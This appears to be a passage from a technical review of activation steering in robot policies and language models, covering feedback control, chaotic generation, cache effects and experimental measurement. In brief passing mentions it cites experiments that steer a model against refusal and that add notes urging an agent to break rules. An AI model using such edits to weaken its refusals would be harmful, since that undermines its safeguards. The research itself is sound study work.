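Some fixed edits designed to improve success do so considerably. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell the activations of successful runs from those of failed ones, and used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. On 15 altered LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, while a random direction left it at 44.0%. They chose the strength for each task from five values, with 20 trial runs per value. On some tasks success kept rising with strength, but on others it rose at moderate strengths and fell at high ones.

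These vectors corrected specific mistakes. In one task, the robot kept picking up butter instead of alphabet soup. The vector that fixed this lowered success from about 59% to 46% in a different scene, where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* also learns from successes and failures, but it filters the activations instead of adding a vector. From the activations in successful runs it builds a *conceptor*, a matrix that keeps directions in which they vary a lot and shrinks the rest. A direction with variance λ keeps a fraction λ / (λ + k) of its size, where k sets how strict the filter is. At k = 1, a variance of 9 keeps 90% and a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%. COAST combines the filter for successes with the reverse of the filter for failures to get a matrix C, and replaces the activations h with

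h′ = (1 − β) h + β C h

The strength β and the matrix stay the same from one robot action to the next. The size of the change still varies because it depends on h, but the method does not check whether the edit is working.

On LIBERO's long tasks, COAST raised the success of a partly trained policy from 43% to as much as 80%. The researchers tracked the network's activations along the direction that best separated successes from failures. Steered runs that succeeded stayed close to the average path of unedited successes. The steered failures mentioned in the first section drifted back to the path of unedited failures even though the edit was still on.

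A sustained edit guarantees a change to the current activations but not a lasting change to their trajectory. If the robot still misses the object, its camera shows the same scene as in an ordinary failure, and those observations can push the activations back toward failure-like values. The plot can't show whether this drift or the failure came first, since a run that is failing for any other reason will also produce failure-like activations. But a controller that monitored this direction could at least detect the drift and respond.

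COAST's gains may also depend on the policy. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026), Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues reimplemented COAST on fully trained policies and found that success on 62 difficult LIBERO tasks barely changed, rising from 5.3% to 6.5%. Lei and colleagues note that some of the original tests used early checkpoints, whose mistakes may have been easier to correct.

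### Edits learned through the simulator

The strongest evidence for adjusting an edit during an episode comes from the drone policy of Das and colleagues. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's activations as a list of numbers that are mostly zero. They picked the numbers most related to the desired behaviour, and a second policy then changed each of them at every step:

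ℓ′ = mₜℓ + cₜ

This steering policy chooses the multiplier mₜ and the offset cₜ from the drone's current situation. It learned by flying in the simulator, so its training accounted for how each edit would change later observations. Its reward favoured the desired behaviour and penalised crashes.

Eight drones had to follow changing target speeds in one test and fly in square formations in another. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated environments. A lower error is better.

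| Edit | Speed error (m/s) | Runs without collision | Formation error | Runs without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Fixed vector | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Adjusted by a formula | 0.294 | 99.0% | 0.315 | 95.8% |
| Learned, multiplier only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| Learned, offset only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Learned, both | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.086 | 98.5% |

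Unlike CTRL-STEER on LIBERO, the full method changed the target behaviour greatly and kept the drones almost as safe as before. The comparison with the fixed vector is uneven, though, because no constant edit could follow a changing target speed, and only the learned edits were trained on the task and given information about the target.

The middle rows are more useful for judging feedback. The formula reacts to the drone's state but was not trained on the consequences of its edits, and it achieved little. The multiplier-only version had both feedback and training but achieved even less on speed, probably because multiplying zero still gives zero, so it can't activate anything the base policy isn't already using. Feedback therefore helps only if the edit can produce the correction needed.

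A third task tested the method on surveillance cameras, which the base policy had never encountered. The full edit cut the drones' exposure by about two thirds, and 96.5% of runs had no collisions. In one example with dense camera coverage, the drones avoided all exposure, but some stopped before reaching their goals.

Das and colleagues do not guarantee that the edited loop is stable, and an edit that reacts too strongly could destabilise it, as K = 2 did for the single drone. Good results in 1,000 simulated environments make instability unlikely in similar conditions, but they don't rule it out elsewhere.

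### What feedback can and can't change

Feedback can keep an effect near a chosen size while the edit is on, but it doesn't make the effect outlast the edit. With a = 0.9 in the opening example, the drone's 0.80 m displacement shrinks to about 0.10 m within 20 steps after the controller switches off.

In a loop that magnifies small differences, feedback can also achieve part of what the fine-tuning described earlier achieves by changing the weights. But the feedback has to act on the directions in which the differences grow. A controller that measures only the height of a robot's hand may hold that height steady while the rest of the arm's movement remains unpredictable.

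Feedback can help most when a mistake is recoverable, because there is still time to respond. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) found this with written instructions rather than activation edits. Instructions updated as the scene changed worked better than one rewritten instruction kept for the whole episode, and they let the robot recover from disturbances partway through a task.

Gökmen and colleagues' own method applies the idea to activations. Each time the policy plans a movement, the method predicts where the hand will end up, compares this with a target position, and sets the edit to close the gap. The correction shrinks as the hand approaches the target. Success rose from 5.3% to 20.6% on the 62 difficult simulated tasks, and from 32% to 79% on a real arm. Part of the gain comes from the target, which the base policy doesn't receive. A plain controller that moved the hand towards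 the target and then handed control to the policy reached 16.7% on the same simulated tasks.

The method lowered success where the base policy was already doing well, from 86.5% to 73.2% when only the appearance of objects changed and from 96.4% to 84.1% when only the wording of the instruction changed. Evidently, the controller needs more than a correct target position to determine when not to steer. Gökmen and colleagues add that steering can only select among movements the policy has already learned.

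Feedback cannot undo an absorbing failure, so it can only help by making one less likely beforehand. Suppose sliding the mug into the microwave takes 20 steps, and a strong edit creates a 5% chance of dropping it for good at each step. Only 36% of runs avoid a drop. If a controller weakens the edit from the first step, cutting the risk to 0.5% per step, 90% of runs avoid one. If it reacts ten steps late, 57% do. The controller therefore needs a signal that changes before the mug falls, and an error in height or speed may not change until afterwards.

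## Language models that read their own output

When a language model writes an answer, the environment is the text itself. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, where a token is a word or part of one. The action is the choice of the next token, and the transition rule adds that token to the end:

next state = current state + chosen token

This rule involves no chance. Ordinary generation can't delete a token, so every action is irreversible. The model can still recover from a mistake by writing "that's wrong" and going on to the right answer, but the mistake stays in the text and is part of the input for every later token.

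For each token, the network also stores lists of numbers, called *keys* and *values*, in a *cache*. Its attention layers use them when processing later tokens. Without an edit, the text fully determines the cache, so the cache adds nothing to the state. After a pulse edit, the cache at the edited position holds numbers that the text alone would not have produced. A pulse can therefore affect later tokens through the text, the cache, or both.

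### Small edits that vanish or jump

Suppose the network gives the token "Sure" a score of 5.0 and "Sorry" a score of 4.6, with every other token far behind. If the model always takes the highest-scoring token (*greedy decoding*), an edit that adds 0.3 to the score of "Sorry" has no effect on the text, while an edit that adds 0.5 changes the first word of the answer. If the model samples at a temperature of 1, the weaker edit raises the probability of "Sorry" from about 0.40 to 0.47. The average effect now changes gradually with the size of the edit, though each run still starts with one word or the other. If the edited and unedited runs use the same random numbers, about 93% of them start with the same word, but under a sustained edit the chance that at least one token has changed grows as the text gets longer.

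Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, observed this all-or-nothing behaviour in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added tiny random vectors to the numbers that represent the prompt, let the model answer by greedy decoding, and compared the internal activations of different runs token by token. In roughly 90% of pairs, both runs began with identical text. During this stretch they differed only in their activations, and the difference sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the distance between the activations grew quickly and then levelled off.

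Within a single pass through the network, the perturbation grew in the first layers, levelled off, and shrank near the end. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. The effect became all or nothing only when the model selected a token.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how many recent tokens each token could attend to. With a window of one token, nothing could carry the perturbation forward, and the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With medium-sized windows, they never separated, because the perturbed prompt left the window before any token changed. The window then held identical text in both runs, so the difference was permanently lost. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window, and the runs separated after a delay.

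These results fit the definition of chaos poorly, although the study describes them as signs of it. In a chaotic system even the smallest differences grow, but here a small enough difference may never change the text. Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves generally fitted the separation badly, and suggest using the number of tokens before the first difference instead. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) made an earlier claim that language models are chaotic, but it relies mainly on how activations change from layer to layer, which is a different question from whether two texts drift apart.

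### A refusal from one edited token

Once a steering edit changes a token, the rest of the answer can follow from that token without further editing. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested steering edits that start at the last token of the prompt and stop there or a few tokens later. In one example, a user asked how to synthesise an opioid. After steering at the last prompt token alone, the model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a full refusal without further steering.

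Across four models and five tasks, editing one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of editing every token, with less damage to the models' general abilities. Two of the tasks concerned the format of the final answer to a maths problem. The edit still had an effect on these tasks, even though it ended long before the model finished writing out its reasoning and gave the answer. It is harder to see how the first few words of a calculation would determine the format of its last line than how an opening word like "Sorry" would lead to a refusal. Zhu and Zhu note that they can't tell from their experiments whether the text or a lasting internal state carried the effect.

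In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite. They steered two models on simple word tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense or translating from English to Spanish. They added a vector at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any other changes it had caused in between. If the network had quickly converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

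In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, or at blocks 18 to 25 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The surviving effect is not clear evidence of a lasting task representation, because comparison vectors unrelated to the task also began to affect the answer when subtracted late enough.

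The two results are compatible because they concern different stages. Shih and colleagues removed the vector before the network had chosen a token, while Zhu and Zhu left their edit in place until it had chosen one. An edit may have to act through most of the network to change a token, but once that token is in the text, the model reads it like any other. Subtracting the vector early also leaves the later layers with nearly normal keys and values, so little of the edit remains in the cache. This explanation is an inference, because the studies used different tasks and vectors, but neither result contradicts it.

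### Text or cache

Zhu and Zhu give a formula for how much a single edit can do through the cache. A later token reads each earlier position in proportion to an attention weight aᵢ. For one attention head, with everything else held fixed, adding a vector r with strength β at position j has roughly the same effect as adding it with strength λ at every position in a set S if

β = λ × (sum of aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

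If five edited tokens receive equal attention, a single edit has to be five times as strong to replace them. In a test against 128 edited tokens, this formula's strength matched the attention output better, on average, than the other strengths tried. But matching one head's output doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because repeated edits also change the activations that later layers and tokens build on.

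Direct measurements of the cache have given mixed results. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at every paragraph break to reduce expressions of doubt. Among the sixth to tenth paragraphs, 41.8% began with doubt without the edit and 0.4% with it, and the effect did not fade over long answers. To isolate the cache, the study ran each finished answer through the model twice with identical tokens, once with the edits and once without. At the tokens right after a steered break, about 1% of the total, the edit changed the probability by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and the probabilities of those tokens hardly changed, so the effect lasted here because the study reapplied the edit at every paragraph break.

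*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) found a case in which the cache alone carried the effect of steering. The study steered models only while they read a passage about a visit, then switched the steering off before they made a choice. The choices shifted with the steering strength, even though the text was the same at every strength. The study also combined keys from a steered run with values from an unsteered one, and the reverse, and found that the relative contributions of keys and values differed between models. One strong exposure generally had more effect than six weak ones with the same total strength.

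These findings are compatible. Most tokens in a long answer are nearly certain given the text before them, so a small change in the cache rarely matters. But a choice between two options can be close enough that the same change reverses it.

A hidden change can also pass from the cache into the text. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations at one written token but left the token unchanged, so the activations no longer matched the text. In two versions of the task, the model computed its next state from the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

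The model then wrote the result down and based later states on it, so the edit only had to last long enough to affect one written state. When the model generated the whole sequence itself, it stayed on the altered course about 86% of the time at each of the next three states in one version of the task, and less reliably in the other.

### Wrong answers that are hard to leave

If written text makes an effect persist, it may do so more strongly for some answers than for others. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for this asymmetry in Qwen2.5-1.5B by sampling 20 answers to each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct answers and at least two *hallucinations*, which are fluent but false statements. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model sometimes correctly wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes wrote Yangon.

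For eight of these prompts, Akarlar copied the activations at one layer and one token from one run into another run of the same prompt:

| Test, with the copy made just after the first written token | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from a wrong run, copied into a correct run: answer becomes wrong | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Activations from a correct run, copied into a wrong run: answer becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

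Without copying, 10.4% of fresh samples were correct. Copying at four successive tokens instead of one raised the correction rate at layer 20 from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a basin of attraction that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

The evidence for this is limited because it comes from one small model, with 24 trials per condition. The 95% interval is 69% to 96% for the 87.5% rate (21 trials) and 18% to 53% for the 33.3% rate (8 trials). Picking the best of 28 layers also inflates both rates. In the study's other tests of the same layer and token, the corruption rate was about 58% to 67%. The averages over all layers are a fairer comparison, and they still differ by a factor of four.

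The larger problem is how to interpret the asymmetry. The first token is already in the text when the copy is made, and it usually differs between the two runs. A wrong run therefore keeps its wrong first token, which helps explain why correction is hard. But a correct run also keeps its correct first token, so the fact that text can't be undone doesn't alone explain why corruption is easy.

The model's usual behaviour might explain the difference between the two directions of copying. Over the 27 prompts, about 55% of ordinary samples were hallucinations and 32% were correct, and the eight prompts used for copying were even harder. If a copy merely disrupts a run, and the model then continues as it usually would, most disrupted runs will end up wrong whichever way the copy went. The study's control copies all went into wrong runs, so it has no matching baseline for corruption, such as how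 often correct runs go wrong after receiving activations from an unrelated prompt.

There are also more ways to spoil an answer than to repair one, since almost any damage can make a model lose the name Naypyidaw, but only specific information can supply it. A basin of attraction could explain the results, but a simple tendency to get these questions wrong would produce much the same pattern.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

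The jump from one token to another makes ordinary generation hard to analyse with Lyapunov exponents, which describe the growth of very small differences. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop without such jumps. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x. Instead of choosing a next token, the loop averages the vectors that represent all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back in place of x:

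F(x) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …, with p = softmax(z(x) / T)

Here eᵢ is the vector for token i, z(x) is the list of scores the network gives the tokens, and T is the temperature. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The average is called a *soft token*.

For a very small difference between two runs, one step multiplies the difference by the derivative of F. In a model that uses the same token vectors for input and output, the derivative is a product of three factors:

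DF(x) = (1/T) × C × J(x)

- J(x) describes how much the network's final activations change when its input changes.
- C is the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities. It is large when several very different tokens are all likely.
- 1/T makes the probabilities more sensitive to the scores at low temperatures.

If only two tokens are possible and they are a distance D apart, C is p(1 − p)D², where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25D² when the tokens are equally likely but only about 0.01D² when one has a probability of 0.99. Small differences therefore grow most easily when tokens have similar probabilities.

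At very high temperatures, 1/T is so small that the loop contracts and settles at the same point wherever it starts. At very low temperatures, one token usually takes nearly all the probability, and C shrinks faster than 1/T grows. Chaos should therefore be easiest to find at temperatures in between. In four long scans without steering, Jones found chaos at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, mixed with settings at which the loop repeated itself.

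### How steering makes the loop chaotic

Jones steered the loop by adding a fixed vector v with strength α to every position at a middle layer. At α = 0.07, the added vector is 7% as long as a typical activation vector. As discussed earlier, adding a constant to the next state leaves the contraction factor unchanged. Here, though, the added vector passes through many nonlinear layers before it affects the output, so it can change both C and J.

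In Qwen2.5-0.5B, steering acted mainly through competition between tokens. Jones split the growth at each step into a part from the network and a part from turning the network's final activations into the next soft token. The second part was about 13 times larger in chaotic loops than in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while the network's part was almost the same.

The table shows how sensitive the loop can be to the strength of the edit. The temperature is about 0.70 throughout, and the text consists of the most probable token at each step.

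| Strength | Start | Text | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0642 | Usual | "The existence", one paragraph after another | −0.13 |
| 0.0642 | From an "is it" loop | "is it is it …" | −1.19 |
| 0.0652 | Usual | Irregular mix of "The question" and "The existence" | +0.095 |
| 0.0652 | From an "is it" loop | "is it is it …" | −1.29 |

Making the edit less than 2% stronger turned a repeating text into a chaotic one when the loop began from the usual starting point. The same change hardly mattered from the other starting point, because the loop was in a different basin of attraction.

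The vector in these tests came from sentences about philosophy, but its meaning did not cause the chaos. In one scan, 6.8% of the combinations of strength and temperature were chaotic with the philosophy vector, compared with 7.6% to 12.5% with three random vectors of the same length. Steering also caused chaos in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, where a "hostility" vector made 20.8% of the combinations in one region chaotic.

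Text can also look periodic when the loop producing it is chaotic. In one loop, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle throughout a 2,000-step run, although the exponent was positive (0.091) and the underlying probabilities never settled into a pattern.

### When rounding errors change the text

Computers usually process several requests to a language model together, in a batch. Grouping the requests differently can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn can change the rounding errors. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each, changing only the grouping. Within the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones.

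The chaotic runs separated at about the time predicted from their exponents. Repeated runs were bit-for-bit identical when Jones kept the grouping fixed.

This contrast depends on high-precision arithmetic. In bfloat16, a common lower-precision number format, almost all pairs of runs separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones. The rounding errors were presumably too large for the growth rate of tiny differences to matter.

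### From the loop to ordinary answers

Unlike this loop, ordinary generation feeds back one chosen token, so differences too small to change the choice don't enter the text. It also keeps everything it has written, whereas the loop replaces its single vector at every step. Ordinary generation therefore never returns to exactly the same state, even when it repeats a sentence, because the text before that sentence is longer each time.

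Jones also tested how much the grouping of requests changed real answers. On 256 school maths problems, it changed 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers under ordinary greedy decoding and 21% under Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds back soft tokens. But the model solved at most 30% of the problems with Soft Thinking, compared with 89% with ordinary decoding. Grouping still changed 17.6% of answers when the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, so the averaging itself may not be the cause.

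In three stronger reasoning models, grouping changed between 10% and 22% of answers when the models sampled ordinary tokens. All of these changes occurred on problems where the model ran into a length limit, and none occurred in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits.

Whether the loop is chaotic is also a poor guide to how well the model answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loops were chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems. In another test, slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour for 508 of 1,000 prompts. Accuracy was 0.36 percentage points higher when the loop was chaotic, which could be due to chance.

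## Measuring what becomes of an edit

If a simulator can save and reload its full state, a researcher can start an edited and an unedited run from the same moment and watch what happens to the difference between them. The procedure resembles the replay method that Grushin and colleagues used to measure criticality:

1. Run the base policy to some step. Save everything that affects the future, including the environment's state, the policy's memory or cache, and the state of the random number generator.
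2. Continue twice without an edit, using the same random numbers. Any difference between these runs comes from the computer, through rounding errors for example, and smaller effects than this don't count.
3. Reload the saved state, apply the edit for one step, remove it, and continue with the same random numbers.
4. Reload again and leave the edit on until the episode ends.
5. Repeat from many saved states, with new random numbers for each state.

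The pulse tests the base loop on its own, whereas the sustained edit can also change the loop.

### Three plots

The first plot shows the distance between the edited and unedited states at each step. On a log scale, exponential growth or decay appears as a straight line. The second shows the share of episodes that have entered an absorbing state by each step, with separate curves for success and failure. The third shows the distribution of returns.

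| Mechanism | Distance after a pulse | Distance under a sustained edit | Share absorbed | Returns after a pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | Falls in a straight line | Levels off | Little change | Almost the same |
| Neutral direction | Stays level | Keeps growing, but not exponentially | Little change | Depends on the task |
| Absorbing state | Jumps in some pairs and stays there | Jumps in more and more pairs | Changes for good | Some runs move to another peak |
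| Chaos | Rises in a straight line, then levels off | Much the same | Little change | Single runs change, but the distribution hardly does |
| Another basin | Falls after a weak pulse, stays high after a strong one | Jumps above some strength | Little change | Can shift after a strong pulse |

These are the patterns for pure cases, and a real task may show several at once. Plotting a robot's position and posture separately helps, since one can recover without the other. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, many pairs will have a distance of exactly zero, which a log scale can't show. A plot can instead show the share of pairs that have separated and the median distance among them.

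### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the base policy in three tasks reaches too far with probability 0.1 on the first step, and a pulse raises this to 0.2. The per-step effect is the same in all three, with a total variation distance of 0.1 and a KL divergence of about 0.04. In 1,000 pairs of runs with shared random numbers, about 100 pairs take different first actions, which puts their states 0.01 apart.

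In task 1, the gap then shrinks by 20% per step. In task 2, reaching too far knocks a cup off a table. In task 3, the gap grows by 15% per step until it levels off at about 1. All numbers below are invented or follow from these assumptions.

| | Task 1: contraction | Task 2: absorbing state | Task 3: chaos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the changed pairs after 10 steps | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| After 30 steps | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
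| After 60 steps | Almost zero | 0.5 | 1 |
| Episodes with a broken cup, unedited and edited | None | 10% and 20% | None |
| Average return, unedited and edited | 80 and 80 | 72.5 and 65 | 80 and 80 |
| Returns in the changed pairs | Almost equal | 80 without the edit, 5 with it | Typically 14 points apart, in either direction |

Average return changes only in the second task. In the third, the pulse changes individual returns a lot, but it raises them about as often as it lowers them.

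A sustained edit gives different results. In task 1, if each changed action pushes the same way, the average gap levels off at about 0.005. In task 2, if the cup is at risk on every step, it has fallen in 41% of unedited runs and 67% of edited runs after 5 steps. After 30 steps, the figures are 96% and almost 100%, so a researcher who measured only then would miss most of the effect.

### Patterns that are easy to confuse

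Chaos and a change of basin can both leave two runs permanently far apart. If actions are continuous, repeating the test with a weaker pulse can show which one is responsible. In a chaotic loop, the weaker pulse only delays the separation, and in task 3 a pulse ten times weaker would delay it by about 16 steps. If the cause is a change of basin, a pulse too weak to cross the basin boundary has no lasting effect. With discrete actions, a weaker edit changes the action less often rather than by a smaller amount, so it is better to compare the states that many edited and unedited runs reach late in the episode. After a pulse in a chaotic loop, the two groups are spread over the same states in about the same proportions, but after a change of basin they usually aren't.

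When episodes end early, the measurements can falsely suggest contraction. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs of edited and unedited runs stay 0.1 apart, while the edited runs in the other 20 drift to a distance of 1 and crash. The average distance is 0.28 before the crashes. If the analysis drops the pairs with crashed runs, the average falls to 0.1, although no pair has come closer together. Some simulators also put every finished episode in the same final state, which makes the distance between two finished runs zero. Showing the number of surviving pairs under the plot makes both problems visible.

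An average can also hide differences between pairs. If 5% of pairs end up 1 apart and the rest come back together, the average distance stays at 0.05, which looks like a small persistent effect that no pair has. Plotting a few individual curves next to the median would show this. A slowly contracting loop can also look neutral in a short test, since a gap that shrinks by 1% per step is still 78% of its original size after 25 steps.

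### Random directions, several strengths and failed runs

To attribute an effect to a particular steering vector, researchers compare it with random vectors. Matching their lengths isn't enough, because a network may be much more sensitive in some directions than in others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the KL divergence instead. For a weak edit of strength c along v, the average KL divergence κ and the change in a behaviour score s are roughly

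κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c v·∇s

where F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. Eliminating c gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × v·∇s / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, the remaining factor is how well the direction aligns with the behaviour. If vᵀFv is 4 for the steering vector and 0.04 for a random vector of the same length, the random vector must be applied at ten times the strength to produce the same KL divergence.

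Raj (2026) used this control on four language models in *How Far Can You Steer?*. Across 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and strength, the real vectors moved the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average. Random vectors whose KL divergence was within 10% of the real vector's had almost no average effect.

A single random vector can still have an effect, so it is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. Luo and colleagues also built vectors from the same pairs of examples as the real one, but swapped the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs. A quarter of these vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, so they were partly the same edit. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting this similarity.

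For an agent, one can match two edits by the KL divergence of their action probabilities from the base policy's, measured on states the base policy visits. Under a sustained edit, the two edited policies soon visit different states, so the divergence should also be measured on those. In a chaotic loop, any disturbance can separate the runs, so the comparison should also include random pulses that displace the state as far as the edits do.

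Testing an edit at only one strength can be misleading. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, doubling the strength of a harmless edit made it damaging. It also helps to test the edit with its sign reversed. Raj chose vectors that moved multiple-choice answers in opposite directions when added and subtracted. In free-form answers, however, both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4, which looks more like general damage than control of the behaviour.

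Failed runs should be included in the averages. Raj excluded 12 of 288 groups of free-form answers because at least one answer in the group did not end, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from one model, Llama 3.1, and seven of them came from steering against refusal. That condition had only 24 prompts for that model, so the exclusion removed nearly a third of it, though few groups overall, and probably removed the runs that steering had disturbed most. An alternative is to count an unfinished answer as a separate kind of failure.

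### Why shared random numbers stop helping

Let X be the return of the edited run and Y that of the unedited one. As Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain for simulated epidemics, the noise in the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose each return has a standard deviation of 10. If the two returns have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their difference is 10, and 10 pairs are enough for a standard error of one point. If they are uncorrelated, the variance is 200 and the same precision takes 200 pairs. *DC-Ada* (2026), a study of robot teams, notes that the covariance is typically positive when the change is small and the trajectories stay similar.

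One reason the benefit fades is that most simulators take all their random numbers from a single stream. If the edited run uses one number that the unedited run doesn't, every later number shifts by one place, and the number that sets a gust of wind in one run sets the sensor noise in the other. Klein and colleagues therefore give each type of decision its own stream. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, go further and compute each number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "gust at step 40", so that its value doesn't depend on earlier events.

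They also suggest a placebo test, which for steering would be an edit of strength zero that still runs all the editing code. If this edit changes the trajectory, the edited and unedited runs are using different random numbers. If it changes nothing, the two runs may still start to use different random numbers later. In *When to Refine* (2026), for example, some episodes in a batch could end before others, which changed the random numbers that later steps received.

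Even when the random events in two runs are perfectly aligned, the same event can have different consequences in different states. A gust that pushes one drone into a wall may push the other into open air. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) splits the variance of the return into a part that the environment's random events explain on their own and a remainder, which includes this interaction between events and states. Sharing the events between two runs of the same policy removes only the first part from the difference between their returns. That part can be large. When *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) ran several copies of an agent from the same state, sharing the environment's random numbers removed 69% of the average spread in their results. In a chaotic loop, though, the runs eventually become unrelated, so pairing them reduces the variance little or not at all late in the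 episode.

When a policy picks actions at random, runs with and without the edit can differ more often than they need to, even if they share random numbers. Suppose the policy picks among four actions with probability 0.25 each, and an edit changes these to 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The total variation distance is 0.1, so the two runs could pick the same action 90% of the time. The usual sampling method lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and picks the action where a random number lands. The edit moves all three boundaries between actions by 0.1, so two runs that share the random number agree only 70% of the time.

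*Maximal coupling* reaches the full 90%. It gives both runs the same action with probability 1 minus the total variation, and otherwise draws from the leftover probabilities. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) compared this method with a shared random number on made-up distributions with 32 options. At a total variation of 0.18, runs agreed 82% of the time with maximal coupling and 41% with a shared random number. The 41% depends heavily on the distributions, and it can fall below 1% with 100,000 options, which is closer to the size of a language model's vocabulary.

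Neither method changes the true average difference in return, because each run still follows its own correct probabilities. But the choice does affect the distance plot, because a poor coupling makes runs separate earlier and more often than the edit requires.

### Direct and total effects in agent trajectories

Mahale uses these ideas to ask which step of an AI agent's run caused its final decision. The paper takes five types of intervention from earlier work by Jaineet Shah: drawing a step's action again from the same policy, forcing an action, forcing an observation, changing the context, and changing the policy. A steering edit is closest to the last type, but Mahale mainly redraws actions. The effect of a redrawn step can then mean three things:

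- the total effect with new random numbers, where all later steps decide again at random
- the total effect with the recorded random numbers, where later steps decide again but with the same luck
- the direct effect, where later steps repeat their recorded actions

In a four-step example, steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin flips worth 0 or 1. Step 3 copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3, so steps 0 and 2 have no influence on it. In the recorded run, steps 1 and 3 are both 1, so the outcome is 1.

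| Redrawn step | Total effect, new random numbers | Total effect, recorded random numbers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (copies step 1) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, step 0 seems as important as step 1, because redrawing step 0 also flips the coin for step 1 again and lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0.5. The same mistake can occur in a steering experiment. If a researcher picks a recorded success, reruns it with an edit and new random numbers, and sees the success rate drop, the edit may have had no effect. Unedited reruns from the same state would show whether the recorded success was luck.

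The recorded random numbers solve this problem, but with them a total effect of zero in a single run doesn't prove that a step had no influence. In the 10% of runs where step 3 does the opposite of step 1, any change to step 1 cancels out, so the outcome is always 0.5. The total effect of step 1 is then exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. Redrawing also can't show the effect of a step where the policy always picks the same action.

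Goyal's robot experiments measured a counterpart of the direct effect by replaying the remaining actions after a disturbance. Adding a replay run to the procedure above separates the environment's effect on a difference from the policy's reaction to it. However, the policy may rarely choose the replayed actions in the new situation. In the example, when step 1 changes, the policy would repeat the recorded step 3 only 10% of the time. Mahale tested these estimates only on artificial chains like this one, and published a plan for a test on a live agent but did not run the test.

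### When no one can reload the state

A physical robot or a live website can't be returned to an earlier moment and rerun without the edit. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead randomize whether to intervene, with probability ½ at each eligible point in a run. They review an agent's proposed tool calls, or add notes urging it to break a rule, rather than edit activations. But among other quantities, they estimate the effect of one intervention followed by none, which is the equivalent of a pulse.

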